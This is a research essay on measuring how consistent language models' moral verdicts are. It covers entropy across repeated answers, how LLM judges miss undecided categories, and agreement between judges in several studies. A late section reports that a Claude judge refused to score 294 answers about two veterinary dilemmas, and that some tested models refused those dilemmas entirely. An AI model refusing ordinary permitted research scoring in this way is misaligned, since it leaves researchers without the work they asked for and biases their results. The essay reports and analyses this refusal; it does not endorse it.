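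*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons why a question can have more than one correct response. A question is ambiguous if it lacks the information needed to settle its interpretation. For example, when asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may take the word to mean a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may take it as a wartime slur. A question is vague if it doesn't specify where to draw a line. The answer "wrong unless she agreed" responds to missing information. "Wrong if it hurt her badly enough" would remain unclear even if the question described her reaction in full, because it doesn't specify how much hurt is enough.

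If the question leaves out a fact, the researcher can add it and ask again. She writes one version in which the sister agreed and another in which the sister didn't, and samples ten answers to each. Suppose all ten answers to the first version are "permissible", and the second version gets eight "wrong" and two "permissible". The entropies are 0 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.36. Pooling all twenty answers gives 0.97 bits, so 0.61 bits of that come from whether the sister agreed and not from inconsistency about a given case. Guerdan and colleagues suggest developing tools to measure how much added context reduces uncertainty in this way.

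The method needs many more answers when several facts are missing. Three yes-or-no facts make eight versions of the question, or eighty answers at ten per version. It also no longer tests how the model responds to the question as people would normally ask it, including whether it points out that something is missing.

Recording the condition avoids the extra sampling. The judge records each verdict with the fact it depends on, and the researcher computes one entropy for when that fact holds and another for when it doesn't. Suppose six of ten answers are "wrong unless she agreed", three are "wrong" and one is "fine". Treating the conditional answers as undecided gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the unconditional answers apply to both cases, the split when she agreed is 7-3 for "fine", or 0.88 bits. When she didn't agree, it is 9-1 for "wrong", or 0.47 bits.

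The weak point of this coding is its assumption that an unconditional answer covers every case. When the model gave the three unconditional answers of "wrong", it may have taken the question to mean that the sister hadn't agreed. Those answers would then contain no verdict on the case where she had, and the entropy for that case would fall from 0.88 bits to zero. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question but rarely ask for clarification. That work used factual questions, but it gives a reason to doubt the coding assumption. Asking both versions of the question on a small sample would test the assumption.

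### Letting coders mark more than one verdict

A third option is to let the coder mark every verdict that an answer could reasonably support. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the marked options a response set, and compare this with forced choice, where a rater has to pick one. With two verdicts, a forced choice mixes two kinds of answer:

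P(coder picks "wrong") = P(only "wrong" fits) + f × P(both fit)

Here f is the probability that a coder who thinks both verdicts fit will pick "wrong". If half the coders pick "wrong", half may think only "wrong" fits while the rest think only "permissible" does, or every coder may think both fit and pick one at random. Collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish these situations.

The paper proves that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the number of options matches the number of possible sets. For two verdicts, this takes one extra option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both fit. But K verdicts have 2ᴷ − 1 possible sets, so the five Reddit verdicts would need 31 options. Adding a single "it depends" option to five verdicts still leaves out most of the information, and marking several verdicts is more practical.

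This matters for choosing a judge because people and models may resolve unclear cases differently. In the published version of their study, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, while Mistral Small, the best judge according to the response sets, ranked second from last.

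For moral answers, response sets are better suited to checking a judge than to measuring a model's uncertainty. If coders mark both "wrong" and "permissible" for all ten conditional replies about the letters, the entropy of the sets is zero, as it would be with one undecided category. The marks also don't show which verdict goes with which fact, or distinguish a conditional reply from a mixed one. Recording the condition keeps that distinction, so it is the better default when the answers state their conditions clearly. When they don't, adding the fact is worth the extra work.

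### Whether the verdict is the right thing to count

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, dispute the assumption behind all these rules that the verdict is the part of an answer worth measuring. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, but only 48% asked for justifications, and three papers tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

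Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is often no correct verdict for a model to match, because reasonable people disagree on many moral questions. Moral competence also involves noticing which facts matter, but most tests describe a case through its morally relevant features, so the model does not have to identify them. A model could therefore give acceptable verdicts while reasoning badly. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to assess the quality of the reasoning, and whether users can steer a model towards different ethical outlooks.

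The abortion conversations provide some support for this. The judges also scored how far each system's replies leaned to one side before the user asked the direct test question. By the user's last statement of opinion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek then refused to take a position in about three quarters of its answers to the test question, so counting only the verdicts in those answers misses most of the lean it had already shown.

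But much of the objection is to measuring accuracy, and entropy can be calculated without knowing the correct verdict. Three quarters of the surveyed papers compared models' answers with some reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues recommend assessing consistency and reasonableness instead, and verdict entropy measures consistency. The verdict also matters to the person asking, who may have to choose between helping a friend move house and spending the day with a sister.

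Reasoning is also harder to score reliably. In a small pilot for the audit's scoring of earlier replies, the two judges' scores correlated at −0.17, because one rule was based on the user's view and the scale used fixed positions. After Timoneda rewrote the rule, the correlation on a sample of 30 replies was 0.73, still lower than the 0.92 for positions on abortion. Scoring the quality of an argument would probably need even more careful instructions.

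Low entropy is not a sign of good judgment. The verdict may be that cancelling on the friend is wrong in all ten of a model's answers, even if the reasoning leaves out the sister every time. Researchers can still use the verdicts to measure consistency and assess the reasons separately.

### When models are allowed not to choose

The systems in the audit often avoided taking sides without being offered that option. In the kidney-allocation study by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely expressed indecision even when explicitly given the option. Each of the 14 scenarios described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and one version added "flip a coin" as a third choice. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin most often, but still much less often than people did.

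The wording of the option could have been why the models rarely expressed indecision, so the researchers tried four other wordings: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, and "I need more information". The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed indecision, but indecision remained rare in every version. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

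These options don't all mean the same thing. Someone may choose the coin because they can't decide, or because they firmly believe that two equal claims call for a lottery. Hosseini, who led the study that Dickerson and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, has suggested that people may also choose it because they don't want to accept agency over the outcome. A single "undecided" category would combine all three reasons. A request for more information is closer to a conditional answer, and the researcher could respond by supplying it.

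Models nearly always chose an option in the kidney prompts, but most systems usually declined to take a side in the abortion audit. The kidney prompts asked for a choice in a fixed format on a less partisan subject, while the audit used open questions. The two studies also used different models, so it's unclear which difference was responsible, but a commitment rate from one kind of question clearly can't be assumed to hold for another.

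Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach four smaller open models when to be undecided. They trained the models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. Before training, none of the models chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, and they predicted the remaining choices more accurately. Qwen-3 14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

The models still often flipped coins in different cases from people. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in when they find a choice too close to call, and two simpler statistical models trained on the same data predicted the choices about as well as Qwen. A model can therefore have a human-like commitment rate overall but commit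 on different questions than people do, so the rate has to be compared question by question.

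## Should and should-not dilemmas: a judge that drops the undecided categories

Timoneda's two judges often used their label for answers that took no position, while Elkins and Chun tested two judges that had similar labels and never used them. Elkins and Chun's study is mainly about whether a model's moral stance stays the same when "should" is changed to "should not", but it also shows how a judge can look accurate while missing whole categories.

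### A decision first, then the reasoning

Elkins and Chun used 14 dilemmas from seven domains, such as medicine, business and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. Each model saw the dilemma with one of four proposals:

- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
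- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Sixteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.2, each responded 30 times to every proposal for every dilemma at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 26,880 responses.

The model produced these responses by filling in a form that began with "agree" or "disagree", continued with several numerical scores and ended with a short paragraph of reasoning. Because the decision came first, the reasoning may justify it after the fact. The study therefore tests how well people and judges read the reasoning in a forced-choice response, rather than in free-form advice, which doesn't open with a word that steers the reader to one side.

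Elkins and Chun turned each decision into a binary label for whether it endorsed the action. Agreeing with "should rob" and disagreeing with "should not rob" both count as endorsing robbery. By this label, four small open-weight models (1 to 4 billion parameters) endorsed the action in 24% of responses to "should", 77% of responses to "should not" and 100% of responses to the fourth proposal. For eight US commercial models, the figures were 25%, 34% and 57%.

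But the binary label counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, which isn't always right. Someone who thinks you may cancel on your friend but don't have to can consistently reject both "you should cancel" and "you should not cancel". A model could also reject the fourth proposal on the grounds that the father should save his daughter in some lawful way.

### Five categories for the reasoning

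Two trained annotators checked the label by coding 198 responses, 150 of them to the two "should not" proposals. The table gives the final counts and includes invented reasoning about cancelling on the friend.

| Stance | Responses | Reasoning that would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes the action | 110 | "Your friend is relying on you. Cancelling would be wrong." |
| Supports the action | 64 | "You rarely see your sister, so you should cancel." |
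| Uncertain or depends | 12 | "It depends on whether your friend has other help." |
| Refusal or invalid | 11 | "I can't judge personal relationships." |
| Permissible but not required | 1 | "You may cancel, but you don't have to." |

The annotators chose the same stance for 81.8% of responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.78). The project lead settled the disagreements.

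The binary label had marked 102 of these responses as endorsements, but 39 of them (38.2%) did not endorse the action. Of those 39, 25 opposed the action in their reasoning, eight were uncertain, five were refusals and one called the action permissible. The opposite error was rare, as only one of the other 96 responses supported the action.

Correcting the label changes the main result. Averaged over the sixteen models, the binary label gives endorsement rates of about 28% for "should", 42% for "should not" and 65% for the fourth proposal. The human codes, reweighted to represent all the responses, give 34%, 26% and 42%. Stances still shift with the wording, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 37 points to 16, and endorsement is now lower for "should not" than for "should". That last difference could be due to chance, because only 48 of the coded responses came from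 the two affirmative proposals.

### Two verdicts in one response

The annotators also recorded whether each response's decision matched its reasoning. In 26 of the 198 responses (13.1%), the decision contradicted the reasoning. For example, given the proposal "You should not cancel on your friend", the model might select "disagree", which favours cancelling, but then argue against cancelling by writing, "Your friend has planned the day around your help, and letting them down would be unfair."

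A response whose decision and reasoning conflict has no single verdict to extract. The model may have mishandled the "not", in which case the reasoning better reflects its view. Or the decision may better reflect its view, and the model attached a conventional justification that doesn't fit. We can't tell which from the response alone. A rule that reads the decision and a judge that reads the reasoning would return opposite verdicts, even though both read their part correctly.

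The human codes appear to follow the reasoning. The number of conflicts, 26, equals the 25 apparent endorsements that opposed the action plus the one error in the other direction. For the fourth proposal, the two counts also match, at 17 each. So most of the binary label's errors count as errors only if the verdict is taken from the reasoning. Without those 25 responses, 14 of the remaining 77 endorsements would be wrong, or 18%.

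The choice also affects the entropy. If a model selects "disagree" ten times but condemns cancelling in five of its explanations and defends it in the other five, the entropy is 0 bits for the decisions and 1 bit for the explanations. Reporting both entropies and the conflict rate avoids guessing which part represents the model's view.

The small models accounted for 21 of the 26 conflicts, and only two of the twelve commercial models had any. Conflicts were also more common with the "should not" proposals, which were overrepresented in the sample. Giving affirmative and negative proposals equal weight lowers the 13.1% to about 11%.

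### How 81% accuracy hides three missing categories

Elkins and Chun then gave the same 198 responses to GPT-4o-mini. It matched the final human stance in 81.3% of cases, close to the two annotators' 81.8% agreement with each other. By that measure, the model seems an adequate replacement for one annotator.

The scores by category look very different. The judge's F1 was 0.878 for "supports", 0.877 for "opposes" and zero for the other three:

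macro-F1 = (0.878 + 0.877 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.351

This is half the researchers' 0.70 threshold. The judge never used the "uncertain" or "refusal" labels. It did use a third label, which must have been "permissible but not required". The published scores imply that it used this label about five times, always wrongly.

Accuracy hides this because 174 of the 198 responses support or oppose the action, and only 24 fall into the other categories. If u is the share of responses in those other categories, then

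accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on committed responses + u × accuracy on the others

GPT-4o-mini correctly classified about 161 of the 174 committed responses, or 92.5%, and none of the other 24. With u at 12%, its overall accuracy is the reported 81%. If its accuracy on each kind of response stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall to 73% with u at 21%, the share of open answers without a verdict in the Reddit study, and to 22% with u at 76%, DeepSeek's refusal rate on abortion.

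Macro-F1 reveals the failure but is unstable in this sample, because "permissible but not required" contains only one response and determines a fifth of the score. A better judge might have an F1 of 0.88 on both "should" and "should not", 0.60 on "uncertain" and 0.90 on refusals. Its macro-F1 would be 0.65, a fail, if it missed the one permissible response, and 0.85, a pass, if it labeled that response correctly with no false positives. Merging the three rare categories would make the test less sensitive to a single response. GPT-4o-mini would then score between 0.59 and about 0.70, depending on which responses received its five "permissible" labels.

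Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, raise another objection to macro-F1. It includes precision, which changes with the mix of categories in the sample even if the judge's behaviour doesn't. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each category. Their reason is that researchers usually want to compare models, and for any one category

measured difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference

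For GPT-4o-mini and the "uncertain" label, both rates are zero, so the measured difference is always zero. A model that is undecided in 10% of its answers and one that is undecided in 60% would look identical. The missing label also distorts the entropy, in ways that depend on which labels the judge gives those answers instead.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of the responses break a policy. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1, but A preserves 61% of the difference between models, compared with 49% for B. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. The advantage over macro-F1 is modest, and GPT-4o-mini would have been rejected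 under either metric. It had zero recall on three of the five categories, so its balanced accuracy could not exceed 0.40.

### What 24 responses can establish

Elkins and Chun sum up the problem as "the judge refuses to refuse". They conclude that a model judge cannot replace human coders, but their evidence supports a narrower claim.

The 24 rare responses are enough to reject GPT-4o-mini with this prompt as a judge. If the responses are independent, a judge that could recognise 12% of such responses would have only about a 5% chance of missing all 24. The sample is too small to rank two reasonably good judges. If one found eight of the twelve uncertain responses, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

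The choice of judges limits the conclusion more. The only other judge tested, GPT-5-mini, did worse and used just "supports" and "opposes", but both are small models and both received the same fixed prompt. GPT-5-mini does use an extra option in other settings. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges of image-and-text answers, it returned "N/A" for nearly half of one group of deliberately flawed items when the prompt offered that option and explained when to use it. An "N/A" there meant that the judge gave no score, whereas labelling someone else's answer "uncertain" is an ordinary classification, so a tendency not to abstain may not explain the failure in Elkins and Chun's test.

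The prompt may have contributed. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) separate cases where a model fails to apply a clear rule from cases where the rule itself is unclear. They examined a twelve-category scheme for news reports of political violence. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest on the "other" category, which mostly covered whatever didn't fit elsewhere. They rewrote its definition to state when a report does belong there, and also tightened a neighbouring category. On new reports, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, while macro-F1 barely changed.

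The same revisions helped a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. In another scheme, however, a revision based on Gemma's errors improved Gemma's performance in one category but made Llama perform worse. Researchers therefore need to test a revised prompt on the judge they plan to use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also reports that clear classification rules improve agreement with human coders, while techniques such as assigning the model a role add little.

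### Stronger judges and fuller prompts

A test of a larger judge with a fuller prompt suggests that a judge can avoid dropping the undecided categories. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied answers to users who describe manipulative, selfish or callous behaviour and ask for approval. They gave GPT-4o definitions and examples of four categories: answers that reinforce the behaviour, correct it, do some of both ("ambivalent") or refuse to engage. They compared its labels with the majority vote of three annotators.

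| | GPT-4o-mini on forced-choice responses | GPT-4o on answers to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses compared | 198 | 52 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| F1 for uncertain or ambivalent responses | 0 | 0.70 |
| F1 for refusals | 0 | 1.00 |

The two judges have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4o's macro-F1 is more than twice as high. The larger model, the examples and the different kind of text could all have helped, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

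GPT-4o's reported recall of 0.80 for ambivalent answers is probably too high. Henestrosa and colleagues picked about 14 answers from each category the judge had assigned, although it had labelled 532 answers in the full pool corrective and only 38 ambivalent. The published scores imply that two of the 12 "corrective" answers in the final comparison were really ambivalent. If that proportion held for all 532, the judge would have found about 23 ambivalent answers and missed about 89, a recall of around 0.2.

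That estimate rests on only two answers, but a comparison with a second judge is consistent with it. On a later set of 768 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 116 as ambivalent and GPT-4o labelled 39, with 35 answers given that label by both. Henestrosa and colleagues note that when an answer was mixed, GPT-4o usually chose the stronger signal. People also found these answers difficult, since all three annotators agreed on only 28 of the 55 they coded.

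Refusals seem easier to recognise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, adapted the codebook used by their human coders into a prompt for GPT-5.5 and added 25 worked examples. The judge matched the human labels of full, partial or non-compliance for 95 of 100 responses to harmful requests, with a kappa of 0.857.

It may also help to ask the judge first whether a moral answer settles on a side, and to ask which side only if it does. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether an AI agent had held back from acting. It agreed with the human majority on 196 of 200 responses and missed no abstentions. In earlier rounds, the judge had failed to recognise partial abstention, where the agent blocks one step and completes the rest, so the researchers had added that case to the prompt.

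Even strong models have trouble judging where the undecided category begins. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 to label texts as for, against or neutral towards a target, with neutral including texts too ambiguous to call. On Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.83 for "favor", 0.79 for "against" and 0.59 for "neutral". Of its 655 errors, 620 involved the neutral category and 35 confused the two sides. These texts were written by people about topics and claims, but Huang found a similar pattern in moral answers. The judges differed on whether an answer took a side, but agreed on which side when they thought it did.

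*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of social pressure on moral judgments, still used a small judge, GPT-4o-mini, to label replies as A, B or "unclear" when a text-matching rule couldn't read them. It excluded fewer than 2% of replies as unclear. That figure may be low because the prompts asked for a fixed format and the models almost always chose a side, or because the judge avoids the "unclear" label. One way to check is to mix in replies that people have already agreed are undecided and count how many the judge labels "unclear".

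## Stated decisions on twenty dilemmas: two model judges compared

Elkins and Chun's judges never labeled a response "uncertain", but both were small models. Huang used two stronger judges and gave them an easier task. Each prompt described a dilemma with two courses of action and told the model it had to choose one and answer in its own words. Each judge then recorded which course the model chose or marked the answer as making no clear commitment. The judges sometimes disagreed about whether the model had made a choice, but when both recorded one, it was always the same.

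Nineteen of the twenty dilemmas come word for word from a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. Their subjects include sacrificing someone to save others, taking money to give to people in need, and assisted dying. In each, the first option has the greater overall benefit and the other follows a moral rule.

Huang collected free-text answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and tested most of them at several reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in total. The prompt had twelve wordings, and most configurations answered each wording five times, giving sixty answers per dilemma.

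### Why yes/no answers were not enough

Cheung and colleagues found that models' moral verdicts shifted with the phrasing of a yes/no question, while people's did not. The shift may come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes-no bias, but the version without that tuning did not.

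Huang wanted to know what caused the shift. Half the questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and half asked whether it opposed the same action. The order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt also varied. A consistent model says yes to one question and no to the other, so it says yes half the time. Among usable answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning said yes about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and 26% when "no" came first. It favoured "no", and also whichever word came last.

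This makes the entropy of yes/no answers misleading. If a model answers "no" every time to both questions, the entropy is zero for each, even though the two answers contradict each other.

The preference for "no" also appears in models other than Claude and on questions that aren't moral. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to the same questions with neutral A/B options and with yes/no options. In English, the yes/no version increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% across five models.

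Neutral labels don't fully solve the problem. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter meant yes, but GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, still gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time. This rate depended on the wording. It fell to 56%, not clearly different from half, when the whole question was rewritten, rather than only the words "approve" and "oppose" being swapped.

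Free text avoids these labels because the model describes what it would do. A judge then has to read the answer, which adds a possible source of error.

### What the judges agreed on

The two judges were a Claude Opus model and GPT-5.5. They gave the same committed verdict on 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. The table covers the 22,741 answers that both judges scored.

| | GPT judge: chose a course | GPT judge: no clear commitment |
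| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude judge: chose a course | 22,471 | 146 |
| Claude judge: no clear commitment | 13 | 111 |

The judges gave the same label to 99.3% of these answers (kappa 0.985). In all 22,471 cases where both found a commitment, they named the same course of action. Huang calculates an upper limit of about 0.02% on the rate of opposing verdicts, but cautions that the evidence is weaker than 22,471 independent answers would provide, because many are repeats from the same configuration on the same dilemma.

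Huang also tested whether the judges' own prompts affected the verdicts:

- Swapping the order of the two courses changed 2 of the Claude judge's 2,269 labels and 9 of the GPT judge's 2,304.
- Replacing the labels "PRO" and "ANTI" with neutral ones changed 2 of 1,130 and 3 of 1,152.
- When each judge read the same answers three times, its labels varied for 5 of 2,273 answers and 17 of 2,304.

None of these changes turned one course into the other. They all moved an answer between "chose a course" and "no clear commitment".

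The judges were less stable on undecided answers than the percentages indicate. Because few answers were undecided, they had little effect on the percentages. The GPT judge marked 25 answers as uncommitted in at least one of the two orders, and it gave nine of them a different label in the other order.

### Agreement with separate ratings

In separate conversations, the models had also rated the acceptability of each course on numerical scales. Huang compared the difference between the two courses' ratings with the average stance in free text, where a verdict counts as +1 if it favors the course with the greater benefit and −1 if it favors the other. Across 18 dilemmas, the 21 configurations had a median correlation of 0.87, with a range of 0.77 to 0.94.

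This supports the verdicts, since the ratings involve neither a judge nor a yes/no answer. The judges also agreed on every answer they both scored from the two Gemini models, even though Gemini 3 Flash accepted sacrifices that most other models rejected. A judge that assigned the side most models take would have got many of these answers wrong.

But the correlation is a poor test of the undecided category. It leaves out uncommitted answers and averages dozens of verdicts per dilemma, so a few doubtful labels hardly affect it. Using only one judge's verdicts changed the median by less than 0.003, even though the GPT judge labeled about twice as many answers uncommitted as the Claude judge did.

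### The commitment boundary

All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed to a course. At least one judge marked 270 answers as uncommitted, but both judges did so for only 111 of them (41%). Merging the two courses into one "committed" label lowers kappa from 0.985 to 0.58. Percentage agreement is still 99.3%, but nearly all of it is now expected by chance because both judges mark almost every answer as committed.

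One dilemma about an endowment accounted for 77 of the 159 disagreements. The judges disagreed on about 6% of its answers, compared with 0.4% of answers to the other dilemmas. Answers by Claude models accounted for 116 of the disagreements. Those models may write more hedged answers, or the Claude judge may find a commitment more readily in text by a related model. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

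For a single dilemma, the boundary between weak support and no commitment can matter much more than the judges' overall agreement suggests. On one dilemma, both judges found a committed verdict in only 38 of the 60 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning. Suppose all 38 chose the same course. The entropy is 0.95 bits if a judge classifies the other 22 as uncommitted, but zero if it classifies them as weak support for that course.

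Huang coded 120 answers without seeing the judges' labels. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, such as answers that the judges had disagreed on or that one of them had marked as uncommitted.

| Comparison | Answers | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human and Claude judge | 116 | 87.9% | 0.80 |
| Human and GPT judge | 120 | 78.3% | 0.66 |
| Claude judge and GPT judge | 116 | 73.3% | 0.58 |
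| Human, same answers coded again | 25 | 88.0% | 0.80 |

The human and the Claude judge never assigned opposite courses of action to the same answer. The human and the GPT judge did so once, and Huang labeled that answer "no clear commitment" when coding it again.

The Claude judge agreed with the human about as often as the human agreed with the earlier codes, so its agreement may be close to the best possible on these answers, although 25 repeats are too few to be sure. Both judges still score low on uncommitted answers, with an F1, calculated from the published counts, of about 0.61 for the Claude judge and 0.49 for the GPT judge. These scores are much better than the zeros in Elkins and Chun's test, but they come from a sample of difficult answers, so they aren't estimates for the full set.

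The audit was not designed to find mistakes that both judges make. If both read a polite hedge as a decision, the answer counts as one of the 22,471 apparent successes and is less likely to be selected as a hard case. Reading a random sample of those answers would test this, but the sample would have to be large. If someone read 300 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or some 225 answers. That is almost as many as the 257 jointly scored answers that the GPT judge marked as uncommitted.

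### Answers that one judge would not score

The Claude judge refused to score 294 answers, all about two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT judge scored the same answers and marked 291 as favouring the course with the greater benefit and three as uncommitted.

The judge refused only about a quarter of the answers to these dilemmas, so the topic alone didn't always trigger a refusal. The judge may have been more likely to refuse when an answer favoured that course, in which case discarding the refused answers would bias the result. For example, if eight of ten answers favour one course and two favour the other, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the judge refuses six of the eight, the remaining answers split 2-2 and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

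Some of the Claude models being tested also refused these dilemmas. In the fixed-format tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused every question about them, while GPT-5.6 Luna refused none. A judge may therefore share some restrictions with other models from its developer, and a researcher who uses it to score them could lose answers both when the models respond and when the judge scores their responses.

Huang left the two dilemmas out of the main comparisons, so the correlations cover 18 of the 20. A study that needs to keep them can use a judge from another developer to score the unscored answers, as the GPT judge did here. Researchers should report judge refusals separately from the models' own refusals, because an answer that a judge refuses to score may still contain a clear verdict.

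### Why the agreement was so high

The judge and human annotators in the Reddit study agreed on only about half of the open answers. Several features of Huang's design made the task easier.

The judges had two named courses of action to compare with each answer, so they didn't need to work out what counted as blame or who deserved it. The prompt also asked for a decision, and most answers gave one. An answer such as "I would keep my promise and help my friend move" is much easier to classify than three paragraphs about friendship and family that don't reach a decision.

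The judges were also stronger than the ones Elkins and Chun used, and the Claude judge could reason before choosing a label. Both judges could mark an answer as uncommitted instead of guessing a side. Elkins and Chun's judges had a similar option but didn't use it, so the option alone is not enough. Huang did not vary these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The 99.3% also compares two models, which can share mistakes, while the Reddit figure compares a model with people.

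Like GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, the judges' agreement rate depends on the share of undecided answers. Only 1.2% of the jointly scored answers showed no commitment according to at least one judge. If that share were 21%, as for open Reddit answers without a verdict, and the judges still agreed on 41% of those answers and on all the others, their overall agreement would be about 88%.

### What asking for a decision hides

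A model that answers in free-form text can still be required to choose. If a researcher tells it to decide between helping a friend move and seeing a sister, it might reply, "I'd help my friend, but only just." Both judges would record a decision to help, and ten such replies would have zero entropy.

The same model might have said "it depends on whether your friend has other help" if the researcher had asked only for its opinion. The models were told to choose, so the 97.5% commitment rate doesn't measure how often they take a side in ordinary advice.

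The ratings preserve more of this information. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the two courses differed by 0.35 on average, where 1 is the maximum. In an earlier version of the study, free-text stances averaged 0.86 from neutral, equivalent to a 93-7 split. The gap doesn't mean either figure is wrong, because they come from different sets of models and measure different things, and a model can slightly prefer one course yet choose it every time.

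A decision shows what the model would do but not whether it considers the other course wrong, as with the advice dilemmas that named one action. Researchers could have the judge also record whether the answer condemns the rejected course.

To measure the effect of the instruction "you must decide", a researcher could ask the same questions with and without it and compare how often the model commits to a decision. If the model commits in 97% of answers with the instruction and 60% without it, at least 37 percentage points of the higher rate depend on the instruction. The researcher could then check whether the additional decisions favour the same course of action as those the model makes without the instruction.

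### Calculating entropy from the repeated answers

Huang reports average stance in free text, not entropy. For committed answers, one can be calculated from the other. If s is the average stance on a dilemma, the share of answers choosing the +1 course is

p = (1 + s) / 2

An average stance of 0.8 means a 90-10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Like the marginal entropy in MoralChoice, this figure includes differences between wordings.

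Suppose a configuration gives sixty answers, five to each of twelve wordings, with 54 for one course and six for the other. If the six come from six different wordings, the average entropy within a wording is 0.36 bits. If five come from one wording and the sixth from another, the average is only 0.06 bits. The stance is 0.8 and the pooled entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, but in the second case most of the variation comes from how the question was phrased.

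Huang supplies the judges' verdicts with the answers, so a researcher could calculate the entropy separately from each judge's labels, with "no clear commitment" as a third category. Comparing the results would show how much the entropy depends on where a judge draws the line between a clear commitment and none.

The small-sample bias is larger with five answers per wording than with ten. An evenly split model would get an average entropy of 0.83 bits instead of 1, and averaging over twelve wordings doesn't correct this.

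Even two answers to the same prompt provide some information. With two possible verdicts, the chance that a pair disagrees is

d = 2p(1 − p)

When Huang repeated identical fixed-format prompts days or weeks apart, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer 14.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the models didn't change between collections, these rates imply an average entropy per prompt of 0.29 to 0.40 bits for Luna and 0.02 to 0.05 bits for Sonnet. These are ranges because the average depends on whether the disagreements are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on a few. Some of Sonnet's consistency may come from its tendency to answer "no", so its low entropy is not good evidence of firm moral views.

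A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to answer order fell by about half. If a researcher pools answers from both months, the entropy includes the change in the model as well as its uncertainty at either time. Collecting all the repeats for a dilemma close together in time reduces this problem, and repeating some questions later shows whether the model has changed.

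## How judge errors change the entropy and how to correct for them

Huang's judges almost never confused one course of action with the other, but few studies have such clear answers to judge. Researchers calculate the entropy from the judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes can make it higher or lower than the entropy of the model's actual verdicts. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can often calculate the true share of each verdict from the labels, but estimating the entropy from those shares takes more care.

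### From true shares to observed shares

Take a confusion matrix and divide each row by its total. The result, M, gives the probability of each label for each true verdict. If p is the list of true verdict shares and q is the list of shares in the judge's labels, then on average

q = pM, or qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ

The table applies this to the Saturday question, with two possible verdicts and two hypothetical judges. The symmetric judge mislabels 10% of the answers for each verdict. The one-sided judge correctly labels every answer that says "permissible", but it also gives that label to 30% of the answers that say "wrong", perhaps because it mistakes a kind tone for approval. Each split lists "wrong" first.

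| True split | True entropy (bits) | Symmetric judge | One-sided judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-0 | 0 | 90-10, 0.47 bits | 70-30, 0.88 bits |
| 80-20 | 0.72 | 74-26, 0.83 bits | 56-44, 0.99 bits |
| 50-50 | 1 | 50-50, 1 bit | 35-65, 0.93 bits |
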